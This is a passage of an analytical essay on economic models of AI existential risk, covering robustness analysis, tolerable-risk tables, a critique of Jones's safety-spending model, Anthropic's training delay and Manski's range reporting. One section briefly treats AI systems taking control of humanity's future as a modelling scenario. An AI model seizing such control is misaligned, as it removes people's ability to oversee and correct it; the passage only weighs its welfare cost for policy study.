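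Jones's 10 million runs with random inputs tested only parameter robustness. Houlden tested structural robustness by adding growth without AI to Jones's model, which changed the numbers greatly but not the effect of γ. Representational tests are much rarer, because nearly all the models describe a decision-maker who maximises a formula. A simulation of many companies and governments following simple rules would change that framework.

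A failed robustness test can be more useful than a successful one. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) gives an example from research on how communication among scientists affects what they discover. Several simulations agreed, but one built on a different framework did not, which led its creators to identify assumptions that limited where the earlier results applied. Similarly, the reversal in Growiec and Prettner's results on discounting shows that the timing of the danger matters.

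### Which falsehoods are harmless?

Economists often replace one unrealistic assumption with another that is no more realistic. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that this is how economists learn which false assumptions are harmless. Physicists can sometimes use a fundamental theory to calculate how much an idealisation distorts a result, but economists have no such theory.

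Kuorikoski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism under study, Galilean assumptions remove other influences, and tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. In Jones's simplest model, the assumption that each extra unit of consumption brings less benefit is substantial. The assumption that the economy doesn't grow without AI is Galilean, and the assumption that it grows at exactly 10% a year with AI is there for tractability. A result that depends on a tractability assumption may be an artefact of the mathematics.

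Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. It predicts clustering when large factories are efficient, companies have market power and transport is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away like an iceberg. Later economists used ordinary transport costs and a different welfare function, and industry still clustered under the same conditions. But adding a cost for shipping farm goods changed the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues treat this as the discovery of another force that keeps industry spread out, rather than a defect in the original mechanism.

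### The case against

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober made the basic objection to treating agreement as evidence in 1993. If we know that one of several models is true, any result they all share must be true. But usually we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, and then a shared result may be false. In a passage that Kuorikoski and colleagues quote, Orzack and Sober write that agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world", and only data can show whether it does.

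Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most scientific models are partly true and partly false. Suppose several models share a core but differ in their other parts. If the core implies the result when combined with each of these other parts, and they cover every admissible alternative, the core implies the result on its own. If they cover only some of the alternatives, there is still some confidence that it does, and more if they cover a wider range. Scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

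For the one-time gamble on AI, the proof that tolerable risk falls as γ rises covers every possible increase in consumption. Further models with the same core but different growth rates would therefore add no evidence for this result.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, call robustness analysis a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They argue that modellers can never replace all their false assumptions, so a robust theorem may still depend on one that remains. They also doubt that the models are independent, since economists draw alternative assumptions from the same set of modelling tools and may choose those that preserve a favoured result. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds that replacing one false assumption with another only exchanges idealisations, while a modeller who has a true replacement could have used it from the start without robustness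 analysis.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, accept that comparing models is no substitute for data, but claim that it makes the inference from assumptions to conclusions more reliable. They argue that no model could consist only of true assumptions, so demanding this would rule out all modelling. They also argue that rival researchers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. Work on AI and growth offers some support for this, since a reader found the error in Bostrom's table of waiting times, and Thorstad challenged the link between consumption and danger in Aschenbrenner's model. But Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness analysis will not help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

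Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues against the idea that agreement among models would be too great a coincidence if their result were false. If several scales from different manufacturers show the same surprising weight, that weight is probably right, because the object's actual weight causes all the readings. Models' results follow from their assumptions whether or not those assumptions are true, so nothing in the world causes models to agree in this way.

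Kuorikoski and colleagues' 2010 argument also requires models to be independent in a way that Harris thinks they cannot be. If we already know an object's weight, learning that one scale reads it correctly tells us nothing new about another scale. But even if we already know that a result holds in the world, learning that one model produces it makes us expect it from any other model with the same core. Harris finds that a weaker version of the independence condition usually fails too, because most models share false assumptions as well as the core.

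Agreement among models is much weaker evidence when they may share a flaw. Suppose a result is as likely to be true as false, and each model is certain to produce it if it is true and has a 30% chance of producing it if it is false. If the models' errors are independent, agreement among five models raises the odds that the result is true to about 400 to 1. Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a flaw that would affect every model. One model then raises the odds to 3.3 to 1 and five raise them to about 5 to 1, but adding more models cannot raise them above 5 to 1.

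Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, makes a more modest defence. When a modeller derives a result without an assumption that seemed necessary, we should become more confident that the remaining core produces the result. Lehtinen points out that Harris's argument relies on much the same intuition, that one success with a core makes us expect another. In a 2025 paper, McLoone, Orzack and Sober object that a derivation is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner learns nothing from it. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. On this account, robustness strengthens the link between the core and the result, but it doesn't make existing data support the result more strongly.

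With the value of life held fixed in Growiec and Prettner's model, tolerable risk still fell as γ rose, so their unit of consumption cannot be the only cause of the fall. We learned this about the models without any new data, which is a good example of what Lehtinen describes.

But Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that comparing the members of a family of models cannot make the family itself more credible. Growth–risk models have less empirical support than predator–prey models, which ecologists can compare with real populations. Evidence on the value of life comes from people facing small risks to themselves, and nobody can observe how well it extends to extinction.

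How much this matters depends on whether a sign result is a prediction or advice. "Societies become safer as they get richer" is a prediction, and agreement among models is poor evidence for it. "A planner with a higher γ should accept less risk" is advice that follows from stated aims. It needs a valid proof and aims that the reader accepts, so the question is whether it still holds when someone rejects part of the core.

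### Replacing the shared assumptions

The next table changes the one-time gamble in five ways. In each case, AI would multiply consumption by ten, and v is 6.

| Change to the model | Tolerable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| The planner counts the probability of catastrophe double | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| A rival may build AI first, and the loser stays as rich as today | 43% | 23% | 14% |
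| A rival may build AI first, and the loser's consumption falls to a third | 49% | 39% | 45% |
| Spending half of consumption on safety cuts the risk by three-quarters | 85% | 47% | 30% |
| Catastrophe halves today's consumption but kills nobody | 77% | 47% | 25% |

**Expected utility.** Many people give a small chance of disaster more weight than its probability. The second row models this by doubling the probability, which halves the tolerable risk at every γ. The tolerable risk still falls as γ rises under any weighting that gives a higher probability of catastrophe more weight. The same is true for a planner who is cautious about humanity's total welfare, because a higher γ makes the successful future less valuable however the planner values that total. But such a planner's choice depends on both population size and the discount rate, so both of Jones's invariances fail.

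More surprisingly, the principle that free information can't make the best plan worse, which supported Bostrom's result on testing, also fails. Suppose that γ is 2 and the extinction risk is 10%, below the tolerable maximum of 13%. A test shows red or green with equal probability. Every dangerous AI gives the same colour, but the planner doesn't know which. If red means danger, a red result raises the risk to 20% and a green one lowers it to zero. If green means danger, the reverse is true.

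A planner who judges by the worst case adopts AI without the test but refuses it after either result, because the risk could then be 20%. A planner who thinks both meanings of the result are equally likely still puts the risk at 10% and adopts AI. The worst-case planner would do better to avoid the test or commit in advance to ignoring the result.

**A single planner.** Suppose that if one country declines to build AI, a rival builds it with probability π, at the same risk to everyone. The country that declined stays as rich as it is today. Its tolerable risk is then

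p\* = G / ((1 − π)v + G)

where G is again the yearly gain from AI in years of current consumption. Refusing protects humanity only if the rival also refrains, so the country counts only a fraction 1 − π of the possible loss. The table uses a π of 50%. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the country accepts any risk short of certain extinction, and γ makes no difference.

If losing the race would make the country poorer, a higher γ makes that loss matter more. When the loser's consumption falls to a third, the tolerable risk falls from 49% to 39% as γ goes from 1 to 2, then rises to 45% when γ is 3. The same reversal can occur with a single planner if people would become poorer without AI, but competition can cause it even if everyone would be just as rich in a world without AI. This is the most serious failure of the γ result here, because governments and companies are competing.

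**Risk taken as given.** In the simplest models, the planner can accept or refuse a risk but not reduce it. In the fifth row, the planner can also spend half of the new consumption on safety. This reduces the welfare gain from AI by 30% when γ is 1 but by only 3% when γ is 3. The tolerable starting risk still falls as γ rises, because a higher γ makes success less valuable under any safety budget that leaves people richer than today, including the best such budget.

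Conclusions about the effects of faster growth are less secure because they depend on how danger changes with growth and how societies respond to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits relaxes more than one of the shared assumptions at once, but it concerns only the form of regulation, so it doesn't test the effects of γ or the discount rate.

### If humanity survives but loses control

A commenter on Ord's essay rejected the assumption that catastrophe means extinction. The commenter expects most existential risk to come from AI systems, or an undesirable group of people, taking control of the long-run future. People might survive such a takeover, so assigning the resulting future zero value could be wrong.

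Let L be what people would lose each year in a catastrophe, again in years of current consumption. The tolerable risk is then

p\* = G / (G + L)

Extinction makes L equal to v. If a takeover left everyone alive with half of today's consumption, L would be 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 for γ of 1, 2 and 3, and the tolerable risk would be 77%, 47% and 25%. If it made life as bad as life today is good, L would be 12 and the tolerable risk would be 16%, 7% and 4% for the same values of γ. The tolerable risk falls as γ rises whenever L stays the same or grows with γ. But at a γ of 2, it could be 7% or 47% depending on what the takeover was like, and forecasts of extinction don't cover that.

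The discount rate still cancels out if a takeover immediately and permanently leaves people with a fixed fraction of their welfare, but not if people lose control slowly. Suppose that life continues as it is today for 20 years after a takeover and then ends. With γ at 2, the tolerable risk is 15% at a discount rate of 1% and 29% at 5%, because a planner who discounts more cares less about the later loss.

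It also matters whether the planner can wait. In a now-or-never choice, a takeover that left everyone as well off as today would be no loss, so the planner would accept any risk of it. In Bostrom's model, the planner can wait, and such a takeover is almost as bad as extinction because nearly all of the loss is the 1,400-year life that a later, safer launch could have brought. If research cut the risk by 5% a year, the planner would launch once the risk fell to 33% if failure left people with their usual 40 years of life, compared with 32% if it killed everyone.

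The reader also questioned whether discounting could cancel out if AI greatly increased the population. The reader suggested that within five years of an extremely rapid acceleration in technology, each calendar year could contain more than 10²⁰ years of experience, compared with about 8 billion today. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would then accept almost any risk rather than never build AI.

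Such a large future does not justify a longer wait for safety if the planner discounts future welfare. In the earlier example, where AI raises consumption tenfold and waiting cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, a planner with a 1% discount rate would wait up to 12 years. If the future with AI were billions of times as valuable as the present path, the same planner would wait about one year, because each year of delay would postpone far more welfare.

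## Can a decision be made without a reliable number?

A decision can sometimes be made from a rough range, because a planner choosing between two options needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on. A result that gives just the direction of an effect can't settle the choice, because it contains no threshold. Jones's model of safety spending supplies one, but the March 2025 draft undercounts the cost of that spending. Correcting this changes the baseline result from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

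Suppose every tolerable risk in a growth–risk model were a thousand times smaller. Every result about whether a factor raises or lowers the tolerable risk would stay the same. But a planner facing a 1% risk, who would have accepted it under a limit of 13%, would refuse it under the new limit of 0.013%.

### A six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic led to a dispute of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that AI developers need to slow down, though not stop. Anthropic had already delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

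The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

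In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that is long compared with a company's lead can still be a tiny part of the time researchers need. The length of a delay doesn't measure what researchers achieve during it, and one reader of the post added that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

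Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

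Everyone here agrees that slower would be safer, but they disagree about how much slower is enough. The estimate of 2 to 3 days comes from a model with uncertain inputs. Even without the model, we can conclude that a single six-week delay won't postpone anything by a year. It can hardly postpone anything by much more than six weeks, unless it persuades other companies to slow down too.

### The climate precedent

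Economists have already had this argument about climate change. Integrated assessment models combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, and governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called these models "close to useless" for policy analysis. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argued that even this description was generous, because the models also create an illusion of precision.

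The discount rate illustrates the problem. One well-known analysis put the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton and another implied more than $200, mainly because the first used a high discount rate and the second a low one. A US government group chose 3% as a compromise and got $33. Pindyck concludes that the choice of discount rate more or less determines the answer, so the rest of the model is almost a distraction.

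The equations are uncertain too. In one leading model, warming of T degrees reduces GDP to a fraction 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²) of what it would otherwise be. Pindyck says that this formula has no basis in theory or data, and that a cubed term would be just as defensible as a squared one. If we keep only the highest power of T and set both versions to give a 3% loss at 3°C, the squared version gives a 14% loss at 7°C and the cubed version gives 28%. We can't determine which is right from observations of mild warming, but severe warming matters most for policy.

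Modellers often respond to uncertainty by running their models with randomly drawn inputs, as Jones does. Pindyck argues that this achieves nothing when the probability distributions for those inputs are arbitrary. In earlier work, he found that three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different willingness to pay to prevent it.

Pindyck also sets out the best replies to his view, which he says economists such as Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant might make. They might argue that all models simplify, that a problem as complicated as climate change needs a model more than most problems do, and that a poor model may be better than none. They might add that experts who give opinions must already have some model in mind, so it is better to write it down. Pindyck accepts that models help people reason consistently and see what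 each assumption does, but he doesn't accept that they can supply the numbers. His position is close to the view that growth–risk models mainly provide sign results.

Pindyck instead proposes asking experts about catastrophes directly. They might say that without action there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emission cuts required gives a rough social cost of carbon.

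This is easier to understand than a large model, but it still has the main difficulty, which is that the result depends on the discount rate. If we ignore growth, each year's expected loss of 7.5% is worth 4.5% of GDP today at a discount rate of 1% and 0.6% at 5%. Pindyck acknowledges this and suggests trying several rates. If the benefits are large at every reasonable rate, the case for strict policy doesn't depend on which one we choose.

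### Jones's threshold for safety spending

Jones applies much the same test to AI, asking whether large spending on safety is worthwhile across a wide range of inputs. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what people do. Jones's spending model allows for this, since its planner can pay to lower the risk.

In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can prevent at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The planner values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

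Jones then changes one input at a time, and the best level of spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, when only a fifth of the risk is preventable, to 29.5%, when the planner counts one future generation as large as the present one. In the 10 million runs with random inputs, the average is 8.1%. If the maximum extinction risk is raised from 2% to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the share of runs where the best policy is to spend nothing falls from 33% to 13%.

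More effective safety measures can raise or lower the best level of spending. The best level is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the preventable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. Spending rises at first because each dollar removes more risk, then falls because less spending is needed before little preventable risk is left.

Jones finds the case for spending weakest when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Such cases arise more easily than changing one input at a time would suggest. Optimal spending is still 8.3% of GDP if the risk is halved, and 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is preventable, but it falls to zero if both changes are made together. Small amounts are rarely optimal in the model, with fewer than 2% of the random runs giving a figure above zero but below 1% of GDP.

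### The missing years of cost

A more serious problem with these results is that, by Jones's own figures, the best policy costs nearly three times what it gains. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. It cuts their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The error comes from mixing two units of time. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the ten-year period as a single unit when it counts the cost of safety. As a result, the planner pays for safety for ten years, but the draft counts only one year of that cost. Jones's introduction avoids this mistake by spreading a person's willingness to pay over the years before the risk arrives.

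With the full cost included, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so the planner spends nothing. The 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. The next table gives the best yearly spending at different levels of risk, with the other inputs at their baseline values:

| Extinction risk over the decade | Jones's draft | With the full cost | With the full cost, if early spending does more |
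|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 0.4% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 8.6% |

With the full cost, the planner starts to spend when the risk reaches 2.4%. Whether to spend anything doesn't depend on γ, because today's consumption and the value of a life determine both sides of the comparison. By a rough calculation, using the full cost would also raise the share of Jones's random runs in which the best spending is zero from one-third to about five-sixths.

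The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. With the draft's inputs, this holds only if the risk is above about 2.6%. At a risk of 1%, the claim holds if one future generation is counted, which makes the best spending 4.9% of GDP. Jones presents concern for future generations as an extra reason to spend, but it is the only reason to spend in the corrected baseline.

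The last column of the table changes an equation instead of an input. In Jones's formula, the first dollars spent are not especially effective, so even the first dollar may not be worth spending. If the effect instead grows with the square root of spending, the first dollars reduce risk far more than later ones. Spending a year's GDP still removes half of the preventable risk, but the planner now spends something at every level of risk. Nobody has measured which formula is more accurate.

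Forecasts don't settle the matter either. If we spread the medians for this century evenly over the remaining years, AI experts' 3% becomes about 0.4% a decade and superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.05%, both below the 2.4% threshold. But the 5% and 10% medians from the survey of AI researchers are well above it if most of the danger comes in the next decade.

Averaging over the whole range doesn't help, for the reason Pindyck gave. Suppose we know only that the risk is between 0.05% and 10%. Two common ways to express this ignorance lead to different results. The chance that the best spending is zero is 23% if every percentage point is equally likely, but 73% if every doubling of the risk is equally likely.

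### Is underinvestment in safety "colossal"?

Growiec and Prettner use that word for the gap between what a planner would pay for safety and what the world spends. With γ at 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would return to today's level within seven years. Even for a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. The figure for actual worldwide spending in 2020 is $50 million.

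The model's odd unit of consumption has little effect here. At γ = 1 it implies a reasonable value of life, and at γ = 2, with v held at 10.8, the planner would still give up 93% of consumption to remove the 10% risk.

The comparison is weak because the planner's price is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk, and the model doesn't estimate how much risk a given budget would remove. Someone might pay their entire savings for a cure for a fatal disease, but they couldn't work out from that how much to give to a laboratory that may never find one. The spending figure is also six years old, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the number of safety researchers has surely grown since.

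We can turn their model into a threshold by asking how much a budget would have to achieve. With γ at 1, giving up a share f of consumption forever is worthwhile if

log(1 / (1 − f)) ≤ 20.8 × (reduction in the probability of extinction)

where 20.8 is the yearly value of a successful future with AI, measured in the same logarithmic units. A budget of $5 billion a year, a hundred times the 2020 figure, is about 0.027% of American consumption. Even if the United States paid for all of it, the budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 80,000.

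This condition doesn't depend on the starting risk, so people who put that risk at 0.38% and people who put it at 10% can apply the same test. They may still disagree about whether the money would lower the risk enough, and safety research can backfire if it encourages an earlier launch. But the threshold is low enough to make a good case for spending far more than $50 million. It doesn't support spending anywhere near 10% of consumption, because that much spending would have to lower the risk by half a percentage point.

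### Unreliable probabilities and hidden ones

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its likelihood rest on personal judgement.

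A good forecasting record doesn't solve this, because forecasts of unlikely events are very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. Even if every forecast was right, there was a 37% chance of that result, so it barely distinguishes a true risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. It would take about 300 such forecasts for the absence of any disaster to be surprising.

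Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that somebody else's intuition about extinction is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Their criticism applies fully to the table of safety spending, where raising the risk from 1% to 10% raises spending from zero to 15.8% of GDP. It applies less to the one-in-80,000 test, which doesn't need an estimate of the total risk. But that test does need an estimate of what research would achieve, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for the total risk.

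Others reply that any decision assumes such a number, even if nobody states it. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were below some level, which is 2.4% with Jones's other inputs. If officials had to state this belief, others could challenge it. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. A reader can multiply $56,000 by 15.8% and by ten, but can't do a similar check on a claim that the danger is "significant" or, as Amodei writes, that good choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it.

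Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, go further and argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They want governments to rely on this analysis rather than on the value of all future generations, because counting that value would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it. Their argument is strongest for measures that are cheap and known to work. For AI, the argument can fail at a 1% risk in the corrected version of Jones's model if safety spending is as ineffective as the baseline assumes.

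The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An explicit number exposes an assumption to criticism, as its defenders say, but it can also persuade people who never look at the assumption. It does less harm when it is reported with its range.

### Reporting ranges

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that policy analysts should report ranges instead of single numbers. In 2010, the US Congressional Budget Office forecast that health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski cites this as an example of "incredible certitude", because the office gave a single number even though the result depended on how millions of people and companies would react to a complicated law.

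He explains that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable. He therefore recommends starting with the assumptions almost everyone accepts, working out the range of answers they allow, and then showing how each further assumption narrows that range. Readers can then use the range given by the assumptions they accept.

In the one-time gamble with a tenfold rise in consumption and no change in lifespan, the defensible values of γ imply a tolerable risk between 2.7% and 27.7%. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% would accept the gamble at any of these values, but someone who puts it at 10% would still have to defend a particular γ to decide.

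Setting a budget is harder, because the planner has to choose some amount even when the range includes zero. Manski has studied a rule for this called minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the planner picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule requires a range of possible risks but no probabilities within it.

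Suppose the extinction risk over the decade is either 0.05% or 10%, with Jones's other baseline inputs and the full cost of spending. Spending nothing leads to regret worth 2.2 years of current consumption if the risk is 10%. Spending 15.8% of GDP leads to regret worth 1.9 years if the risk is 0.05%. Spending 6.4% keeps the regret below 0.7 years whichever risk is correct.

The rule produces a budget without an estimate of how likely the higher risk is, but someone still has to decide which risks are credible enough to include. If the higher figure were 5% instead of 10%, the budget would be 2.2% of GDP.
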